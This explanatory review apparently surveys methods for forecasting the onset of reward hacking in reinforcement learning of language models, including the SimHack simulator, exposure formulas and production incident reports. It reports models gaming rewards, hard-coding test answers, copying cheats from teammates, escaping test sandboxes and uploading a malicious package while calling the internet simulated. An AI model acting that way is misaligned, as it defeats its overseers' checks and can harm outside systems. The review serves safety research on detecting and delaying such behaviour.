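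Good–Turing, like the rule of three, assumes that the sampling process stays the same. Böhme's fuzzer violated this assumption because it saved inputs that reached new code and built later inputs from them, much as reinforcement learning builds on successful rollouts. Ten minutes into the image library test, the inputs had covered 70.5% of the code. A related extrapolation predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% five minutes later, but actual coverage was 83.3%. The estimates worked well again later, when discoveries had slowed, but that is too late for a forecaster who cares about the first sudden discovery.

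Developers who check for new failures after every test also need a bound that stays valid under repeated checking, because each check is another chance for an ordinary bound to be wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives such a bound on the probability that the next session reveals a new type of failure. In its experiments, the bound held at least 95% of the time throughout testing, including when a language model sorted the failures into types.

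Even a perfect Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind of behaviour would not show how harmful that behaviour is or how strongly training will reinforce it. Most new solution methods are probably unusual but honest. A one-in-a-million chance of a new method could be more dangerous than a one-in-a-thousand chance if the rarer method is an exploit that earns full reward where every honest attempt fails, and the more common ones are all harmless variations. The hazard of reward hacking depends on the share of new methods that are exploits and on whether they take hold after discovery.

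### Forecasts that a developer can defend

One defensible forecast is the probability that a recipe leads to hacking within a stated horizon, such as 1,000 steps. The best basis for it is a set of complete runs of that recipe. If hacking occurs in 5 of 20 runs, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. If it occurs in none, the rule of three applies to whole runs, and 59 clean runs are enough to bound the probability at 5% with 95% confidence.

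This is the same 60-fold ratio, with runs in place of rollouts, but it needs weaker assumptions. Each run includes its own drift in p and its own dependence between rollouts, so p needn't be constant and only the runs must be independent. The developer must still recognize every hack and use the same recipe. The 59 runs would cost about $38 with Prime Intellect's small model and take about 68,000 GPU-hours at the scale used by Sun and colleagues.

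When repeated runs are too expensive, a developer can give an upper bound that includes its assumptions as explicit factors. For example, if p averages up to ten times its starting value during the run and the detector catches half of all exploits, the clean sample must be about 1,200 times the size of the run instead of 60. Such a bound may be useless in practice, but anyone who doubts the factor of ten can replace it and recalculate.

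A forecast can also be a hazard rate that the developer updates as clean steps accumulate. If p is constant, the developer can update the rule-of-three bound, 3/n, after every rollout without making it less reliable. The bound is wrong only if the run is still clean after about 3/p rollouts, which happens 5% of the time however often the developer checks. The developer needs a prior to turn the clean record into a probability of discovery. If all values of p were equally likely beforehand, a run that is clean for its first 400 steps has a one-in-three chance of discovering an exploit in the next 200.

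*Conservative Bayesian inference*, the approach that Salako and Muhammad extend, avoids choosing a complete prior. The assessor states one belief, and the method finds the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Suppose a developer is 50% confident beforehand that p is at most one in 10 million. In the worst case for a claim that p is at most one in 100,000, the other 50% sits just above one in 100,000. After 256,000 clean rollouts, the developer can be at least

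0.975/(0.975 + 0.077) ≈ 93%

confident in the claim, where 0.975 and 0.077 are the chances of a clean record at those two values of p.

All these updates are wrong if p is rising. If p starts at one in a million and doubles every 100 steps, 57% of runs are still clean at step 400, but the true chance of discovery in the next 200 steps is 83% rather than one in three. At step 400, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p of about one in 34,000, which p passes near step 490. A developer who suspects such a rise could count only the latest 200 clean steps. That would double the bound, but p would still pass it about 100 steps later, near step 590.

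## Trials of forecasting onset before training starts

A bound on an exploit's starting probability is of little use once that probability begins to rise. Past training runs can help because they show how fast hacking grows under known conditions. Two studies from late 2026 used such runs to forecast when hacking would begin in new runs, before those runs started.

### How SimHack works

SimHack, the simulator built by Deng and colleagues, uses a table instead of modeling the neural network. Each row covers one training task and records the shares of correct solutions, hacks and all other responses, which add up to one. The researchers filled in the starting table by sampling the untrained policy up to 1,024 times on each task.

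Each simulated training step has four parts:

1. The recipe determines which tasks come up and how many rollouts each one gets.
2. For each of these tasks, the simulator draws that many rollouts at random from the task's three shares.
3. It scores each rollout against the others on the same task, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the shares for every task in the table, including tasks that didn't come up.

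In simplified form, the update is

S(t+1) ∝ α(B) × S(t) + β(B),

where S is the table of shares and B is the batch of simulated rollouts. The multiplicative term α strengthens or weakens tendencies that a task already has. The additive term β introduces new ones, so a hack on one task can make hacking more likely on another.

The full version uses the logarithm of the ratio between a task's hacking share and its "other" share, and does the same for correct solutions. If Δ is the total change in this logarithm so far in training, the next change is AΔ + b, where A and b depend on the batch and take the roles of α and β. The simulator also carries part of each change into later steps and scales it by the learning rate.

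SimHack estimates these effects from *reference runs*, real training runs in which a detector has labelled every rollout. Because estimating a separate effect for every pair of tasks would require far too much data, SimHack gives each task two short lists of numbers, one describing how strongly it influences other tasks and the other how strongly they influence it. SimHack fits these numbers to make the recorded behaviour as likely as possible.

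To forecast onset for a new recipe, the simulator runs 100 times from the same table, with different random rollouts each time. The 100 onset steps form the predicted distribution.

### One simulated step

Suppose attempts at task A are currently 20% correct solutions, 5% hacks and 75% failures, and the simulator draws one hack and three failures. In these environments, a program gets a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the real tests or the flawed check. If all four programs compile, the hack gets 3.5 and each failure gets 0.5. The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30, so the hack's weight is (3.5 − 1.25)/1.30 = 1.73.

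Suppose also that earlier steps have raised task A's hacking logarithm by 0.5, and that the fitted effects give A = 0.2 and b = 0.3 for this batch. The logarithm then rises by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4, which multiplies the ratio of hacks to other attempts by e^0.4, or about 1.49. Rescaling the shares to add up to one gives task A 19.5% correct solutions, 7.3% hacks and 73.2% other attempts.

This step didn't include task B, where 50% of attempts are correct solutions, 1% are hacks and 49% are neither. Training hasn't yet changed the logarithm of task B's hacking share, so the multiplicative term has no effect. If the hack on task A adds 0.2 to that logarithm, task B's hacking share rises from 1% to 1.2%.

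If all four rollouts on task A had been failures that compiled, which happens about 32% of the time, their rewards would have been equal and neither task would have changed. Simulations that start from the same table therefore diverge, as real runs do.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) supports the idea that tasks influence each other, but shows that this influence can also suppress hacking. The researchers trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems, each with one wrong answer that also earned reward. At the start, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability that the network gave to rewarded answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem, because training on the other problems penalized it. When the same wrong answer earned reward on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average. Giving each problem its own parameters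 removed this difference.

### Data and accuracy

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes. The runs included more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the model could replace the function that tested its code. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could earn full reward by writing code that passed only those tests.

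For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then forecast onset for the larger model under eight recipes. They also ran the larger model ten times under each of the eight recipes and randomly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The median onset of one group was the result to predict, and the median onset of the other was a rival forecast. The table gives the average error over 100 such splits.

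| Recipe | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random task order 1 | 13% | 17% |
| Random task order 2 | 14% | 28% |
| Tasks with most early hacking first | 8% | 27% |
| Tasks with most early hacking last | 18% | 45% |
| Easy tasks first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per task | 19% | 40% |
| 64 rollouts per task | 8% | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

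The zeros in the lower-learning-rate row probably mean that most of those runs never reached the 50% threshold. For such runs, the researchers record the last training step as the onset, so the simulator only had to predict that hacking would stay below the threshold until training ended. Without this row, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

SimHack forecast onset better than five real runs did, partly because the median of five runs is noisy. When ten runs are split into two groups of five, the two medians lie on opposite sides of the median of all ten. A forecast at that overall median would have an error of about 12%, roughly half the error of using one group's median to predict the other's. SimHack's error was about the same, so much of it may come from chance variation in the real runs.

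SimHack also ranked recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed onset, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. But with only eight recipes, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.85 would run from about 0.4 to 0.97.

SimHack was less successful with early onsets. The researchers compared the predicted and observed 20th percentiles, the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack. This percentile matters more than the median to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking begins. Their score penalizes late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, against 8.3% for five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the seven recipes with a nonzero loss.

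Once fitted, SimHack takes little compute to use. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. Filling in the starting table takes additional compute, because it requires 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 tasks. That is about a million rollouts, 17 times as many as an average run generates.

### Forecasting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues made a simpler forecast for policies trained against language model judges. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each known trick and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 rollouts per step to get the trick's *exposure*, the number of rewarded samples per step at the starting rates.

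In all 12 main runs where hacking set in, the trick with the highest exposure was the first to reach onset. The trick that the judge accepted most often was first in six of these runs, and the trick that the policy produced most often was first in only two.

From these runs, they derived a formula for the onset step t of a trick with exposure x:

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x.

For x = 3.33, this gives step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. They recorded such forecasts before ten further runs. In four, they blocked one trick with a fixed rule. The predicted trick was correct in three of the four, and each onset fell inside its window. In the other six, they had added only two tricks to the fine-tuning data. The predicted trick was correct every time, and all six onsets fell inside their windows, but they came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

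The forecast applies only to the first trick. In three of the six runs with two added tricks, the second trick took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. These second tricks had exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46 before training, but the judge accepted them more often than the tricks they replaced. Exposure measured on the starting policy doesn't account for competition from an exploit that has already spread.

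The method also correctly predicted in which runs hacking would not begin. Among the 21 runs on hard problems with added tricks, hacking began in 12 of the 13 whose highest exposure was at least 1.92 and in none of the other eight. But the cutoff was derived from some of these runs, so only the nine with judges held out from that analysis were a real test, and the method was right about eight of them.

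### Variation between repeated runs

In the tests of SimHack, the two groups of five runs used the same recipe, so the difference between their medians measures how much onset varies by chance. Excluding the lower-learning-rate recipe, the average difference ranged from 9% to 45%, with a mean of 27%. If the time to onset were exponentially distributed, as it would be with a constant hazard and almost instant amplification, the average difference would be about 96%.

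If onset dates are approximately normal, an average difference of 27% corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 45% of the mean. The spread would be similar if onset required about five chance events in sequence, each with the same constant hazard. The true spread may be wider, because runs with no onset by the end of training were given the last training step as their onset date, which moves the latest dates closer together.

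The tests by Lyu and colleagues also suggest that onset times vary less than exponential waits would. Their formula's errors in ln t have a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 1.28 for an exponential wait with a known mean. The six runs with two added tricks form three pairs, and the runs within each pair differ only in their random seeds. The onset steps were 60 and 50 in one pair, 40 and 40 in another, and 60 and 50 in the third. Exponential waits would produce three pairs this close less than 1% of the time, even after accounting for the researchers checking only every ten steps.

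This regularity isn't surprising, because the policies found these exploits almost immediately. The LeetCode experiment in *Steering RL Training* used the same loophole and the same 4-billion-parameter model as the SimHack tests. Its starting rate was 0.09%, so the first attempt came about 5 steps into the 80 to 100 steps before onset. Chance can still affect the timing of onset through early amplification, when most batches contain no hack.

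Repeated runs can also differ for reasons other than sampling luck. In the multiplication experiment that rewarded the same wrong answer on every problem, the ten seeds ended with between 2% and 56% of the rewarded probability on wrong answers. Li and colleagues used exact average updates, so no run could benefit from a lucky rollout. The variation must come from the seeds' different starting networks, whereas repeated runs of a language model usually start from the same network.

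### Why a higher starting rate can mean a later onset

Deng and colleagues don't isolate why some policies that hack more at the start reach onset later. One possible cause is that their count of hacks includes failed attempts to weaken the tests, so a policy can start with a high hacking rate but earn little reward from it.

The rate can also combine behaviours that differ in how likely they are to become common during training. Among programs that passed only the visible example tests, ordinary faulty solutions were fairly common and deliberate hard-coding of the answers was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate training. The researchers also ranked tasks by how strongly a hack on them encouraged hacking on other tasks. The top example was a program that returned stored answers for three particular grid sizes and 0 for everything else.

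The tasks on which a policy hacks matter too. Lyu and colleagues calculate the average benefit of producing a trick once as

(f − q)/√(q(1 − q)),

where f is the judge's acceptance rate for the trick and q is its acceptance rate for all of the policy's answers. If the judge accepts a trick 60% of the time and 20% of all answers, the value is 1.0. On easier problems, where it accepts 65% of all answers, the value is about −0.1, so training makes the trick rarer however often the policy tries it.

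These findings are compatible with Prime Intellect's claim that a hack's baseline frequency predicts how quickly it emerges. Prime Intellect's runs differed only in the rewarded word, while SimHack compared different policies and recipes, which can differ in everything else that affects amplification. Lyu and colleagues' formula also implies that, for a fixed acceptance rate, a hack that is twice as common should reach onset in about half as many steps.

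In Prime Intellect's own experiments with the word "silver", changing how it scored the visible task could double the time to takeoff, which shows how much these other factors matter. The two studies would conflict only if someone used a formula fitted to one training recipe to predict onset under another.

### Rollout count and task order

In the SimHack experiments, hacking began earlier when there were more rollouts per task. According to the researchers, more rollouts make a rare hack easier to discover and reinforce. At a starting rate of 0.09%, however, going from 16 rollouts to 64 shortens the mean wait for the first attempt only from about 5 steps to just under 2. Most of any larger shift in onset must therefore come from faster amplification.

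Amplification is faster partly because more groups contain a hack. The researchers kept 16 tasks per step, so using 64 rollouts per task quadrupled the total rollouts. At a hacking rate of 0.09%, the expected number of groups per step with at least one hack rises from 0.23 to 0.90. GRPO also gives a lone success more weight in a larger group, about 7.9 instead of 3.9.

The effect might disappear or reverse if the total number of rollouts stayed the same. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a game in which small models could learn to open chests with a hammer they rarely tried. With the same total number of attempts, models trained with larger groups of attempts more often failed to learn this. According to the paper, this is because one success in a group is enough to push the model towards the hammer, so a second adds little.

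For an exploit with a 2% chance per rollout, 1,024 rollouts in groups of 16 give an average of about 17.7 groups with at least one success. In groups of 64, they give only 11.6. If the chance is 0.09% per rollout, the averages are almost equal, at 0.92 and 0.90. Someone who wants to delay hacking therefore can't rely on smaller groups alone, because the total number of rollouts also matters.

Changing the task order had a larger practical benefit. Deng and colleagues designed candidate orders by hand, chose four that SimHack predicted would delay hacking, and trained models on them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders: random, easiest tasks first, tasks with the most early hacking first, and tasks with the most early hacking last. The chosen orders also produced about 4.7% more correct solutions before onset, in relative terms.

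Putting easy tasks first led to earlier hacking than many alternatives did. The researchers suggest this is because the hard tasks are left until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Lyu and colleagues found that hacking set in only on hard problems, which supports this explanation.

These results show that a forecast can be useful without predicting exactly when hacking will start. Across the eight task orders, predicted and actual onset had a rank correlation of 0.79, which was high enough to find orders that nearly doubled the time before hacking. But the loophole was still there, so a delay prevents hacking only if training ends before the model starts to exploit it.

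### What the forecasts required

Both trials depended on knowing the exploits in advance. The SimHack experiments labeled rollouts using a complete set of hidden tests and by checking whether the tests written by the model would accept a trivial placeholder. Lyu and colleagues had rules for recognizing 14 families of tricks. Developers often lack such ways to detect exploits, or have them only for exploits they have already found.

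SimHack also needs reference runs in which hacking has already happened, because runs without a hack give no information about how a hack on one task affects the others. The main test applied what SimHack had learned from a smaller model to a larger one with the same loophole, so it didn't test whether dynamics learned from one loophole could predict those of another.

The target recipe must also draw on the same pool of tasks. SimHack learns separate values for each task, so it has none for a new task. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests why results from one pool might not carry over to another. Rewriting the tests works on every task in the pool, but an exploit that works on only a few could become less common because the other tasks penalize it.

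How a forecast handles zero rates matters most for rare exploits. When no hack appears in a task's starting sample, Deng and colleagues replace the zero with a small positive value, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Suppose this value were one in 10,000 and an exploit never appeared on any task. At 256 rollouts per step, the simulated policy would discover it after about 39 steps on average. If the true rate were one in a million, the real policy would take about 3,900 steps. Neither number would be based on measuring the exploit. Estimates from importance sampling could in principle replace the arbitrary value, but EleutherAI found that its early estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude.

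Someone who knows the rate of a rare behaviour can forecast its discovery. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* adds up the chances that each group in a run will contain a success. The sum is the expected number of successful groups, and it predicted how many of ten runs would learn to use the hammer. The method gives a probability of take-off rather than a date, and it still requires knowing which behaviour to count.

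Forecasting an unspecified failure remains much harder. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts from the training data whether supervised fine-tuning will make a model broadly misaligned. It suggests forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, but leaves unknown failures and reinforcement learning to future work.

SimHack therefore forecasts how training will amplify a known exploit, but not when a policy will discover an unknown one. If a rollout used an exploit that the detector didn't recognize, SimHack would normally count it under "other". Rollouts in that category don't influence any other task in the simulator, so the forecast would show no spread of the exploit, even if it earned full reward every time.

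## Reports from production training and deployed systems

Both forecasting trials started with a list of known exploits, which companies that train commercial models rarely have. These companies' published accounts are less precise than the experiments, but they describe how people noticed behaviour that nobody had planted, and sometimes whether anything had changed beforehand.

### A training run rolled back by three days

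The most detailed published account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes a February 2026 reinforcement learning run for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when nobody had mentioned one. It was also piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint from before these behaviors appeared, and changed the environments.

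If the behaviour was absent from that checkpoint, it became conspicuous within three days. Anthropic doesn't report the number of training steps, the date of the first rewarded example or any measurement that rose beforehand. The behaviour may also have been present in the checkpoint but too rare to notice.

The notes stood out because they appeared where they made no sense. Anthropic traces them to environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer, so the behavior had spread from those tasks to others, as hacking does in SimHack. Staff would probably have taken longer to notice an exploit that stayed in its own environment. In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic didn't detect the tendency to reward hack until late in training.

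After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and flaws were accumulating faster than people could fix or filter them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

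Such a review examines the reward instead of the policy, so it can identify an exploit before the policy discovers it, but it doesn't show when that will happen. Because the hazards of separate exploits add up, a developer with many flawed environments can still safely predict that the model will find some exploit, even without being able to predict when it will find any particular one.

### Audits that missed a severe failure

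In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while continuing to describe the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic says it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its audits before release.

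The incidents happened in tests, not in training, so they are only indirect evidence about when reward hacking begins. Anthropic found no definite root cause, though it suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason some models try to escape test environments more often than others. The assessment is useful here mainly because the company searched its training records for an earlier trend.

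It searched for *biased reasoning*, in which a model recognizes a constraint and then argues its way around it. Anthropic had not tracked this closely across training runs before the incidents. The table gives the share of training episodes that a classifier flagged for mild biased reasoning.

| Model | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
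| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

No model's rate ended higher than it started, and Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of the five late in training. Anyone using this measure to predict which model would behave worst would have ranked Mythos 5 safest. The models trained on different mixtures of environments, so comparisons between them are rough.

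A narrower search did find an unusual pattern in certain computer-use tasks, where Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or dishonest actions and justified them by saying that the environment was simulated. This happened in about 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training, while the late rates for five other models ranged from 0.02% to 0.21%. But Anthropic chose this pattern because it resembled the incident, and it reports an early rate only for Mythos 5. Boettiger and Hastings identified the same selection problem in studies of collapsed populations.

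One weak sign existed before release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them without a few environments designed to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing those environments a mistake. The earlier audits had included no test like a later simulation modelled on the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other models.

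Ordinary audits can miss a model that has learned to hack extensively. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable. The model attacked simulated outside systems to steal an answer key, but it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader to satisfy.

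Predictions work better for behaviour that a developer already knows to count. Williams and colleagues simulated deployment before release. In 8 of 11 comparisons where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue.

### A habit that spread over several models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much slower and mostly harmless case, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff were checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen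 by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

After a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other responses. The reward tended to favour answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

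Mentions of goblins became more common during training, and by nearly the same proportion whether or not the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reused some model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A new model could then start out more likely to mention goblins and wouldn't have to discover the habit by chance, much like the models that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned on a few cheats. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed goblins again as soon as they tested it.

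Someone could have extrapolated a trend in this case, but only after deciding to count how often the word "goblin" appeared. Even then, they couldn't have predicted from the early counts how far the habit would spread, because nobody yet knew which reward was responsible for it.

OpenAI has also reported that during some reinforcement learning runs, o3 and later models reasoned more and more about how their tasks would be graded or overseen. Such reasoning would be a natural precursor to track, but an increase doesn't by itself show that the policy is about to find a particular exploit.

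### Exploits learned from live users

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two exploits the model learned this way.

Cursor originally discarded any example in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Discarded examples avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt normally earned, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The exploit was probably easy to discover, since a model can make an invalid call by accident, but Cursor gives no dates.

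Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed a steep fall in the share of responses containing edits and changed the reward. This is the clearest production case of a routine measurement revealing an exploit while it was still spreading. The measurement tracked the model's behavior rather than its reward. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, whereas real users are less forgiving.

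### Two older cases from games

Game-playing programs provide better records of how long discovery took. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks on the Atari game Q\*bert with an evolution strategy. In each iteration, 798 slightly altered copies of a network played the game, and the best 50 determined the next version. One network finished the first level and then jumped between platforms in a seemingly random pattern. The platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million.

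After at most a fifth of the training time, three runs of the same training had average scores between 5,850 and 8,000, so none stood out. At the end, the averages were about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100. Only one of the three runs found the bug, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the chance that a run finds it. That run's network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games, so someone who watched three games would have had a 39% chance of missing it. Like the frozen plane in Riverraid, the bug was a flaw in the game that observers had no reason to expect from ordinary progress.

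In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders began locking the ramps away. The researchers thought this was the last stage. About 270 million games later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let players push themselves along without touching the ground.

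The irregular gaps of 25, 75, 10 and 270 million games would have been a poor basis for predicting the next strategy. Baker and colleagues also note that a new skill doesn't necessarily change a team's reward. They tracked the stages using other statistics, such as how far boxes moved, but box movement increased only slightly as the seekers learned to ride boxes.

### One discovery can spread without further training

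In all these cases, training had to reinforce a behaviour before it became common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that a behaviour can become common in groups of AI agents without this reinforcement. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all running on models with fixed weights. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited writing special cases for the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

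When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These two groups may have differed in other ways. Agents saw only honest work when none of their teammates had cheated, and cheating may have been harder on those problems. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted the cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, from 9% to 86% in another and from 17% to 58% in a third. The starting rate of 44% was high partly because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

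When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. They may have inferred from the record that cheating was permitted, but the record also contained a working method.

Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% of the other agents in three rounds, or about 57 agents per network. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

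If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a cheat on its own, there is a 23% chance that at least one of 256 agents will find it. Testing agents one at a time would therefore greatly underestimate how common the cheat could become in a group that shares a record.

The effect can fade when the example disappears. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Developers could make the effect last by training on the agents' transcripts, though Vaid didn't test this.

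The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident that seems to have followed a similar course. OpenAI agents adopted exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. But the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it's unclear how much the messages increased the cheating. Vaid's study provides little evidence about how often agents in deployed systems discover a first exploit, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

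### Which cases become public

The published accounts differ in whether anyone saw a trend before noticing the problem.

| Case | When it began | How people noticed | Earlier trend reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes to "the reviewer" | At most three days before the rollback | Staff saw odd comments | None |
| Goblins | By November 2025, possibly earlier | Complaints, then word counts | Rising use across models |
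| Broken tool calls | Not published | Not published | None |
| Clarifying questions | Not published | Falling share of edits | The same fall |
| Q\*bert bug | After the first fifth of training or less | People watched the trained network play | None in the scores |
| Box riding | After about 380 million games | Changes in play | None |

Sudden discoveries may be common in production, but this table can't show how common, because it includes only behaviours that people noticed and chose to publish. People have more time to notice a behaviour that spreads slowly, while one that stays rare or looks like honest work may never be reported. Anthropic missed its fourth incident, from January, in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August.

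Collections of striking cases have the same limitation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) retells the Q\*bert story and adds that the game's original developers hadn't known about the bug, even though people had played the game for decades, although the developers had worked on a different version. The paper collects anecdotes, so it doesn't report how many runs produced nothing surprising.

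Leaving out uneventful runs also makes discovery look earlier than it is. In the one-in-a-million example, if 20 developers each train for 1,000 steps, about five will see the exploit discovered. If only those five publish, every published run will include hacking, and the average discovery will be at about step 480 instead of the true mean of about 3,900.

Even an unbiased date from one run gives little information about the hazard. If the hazard is constant, a 95% confidence interval for the mean wait extends from about a quarter of the observed wait to about 40 times the observed wait. Developers could narrow this interval by publishing the length of every run of a recipe and the step, if any, at which that run first rewarded a hack.
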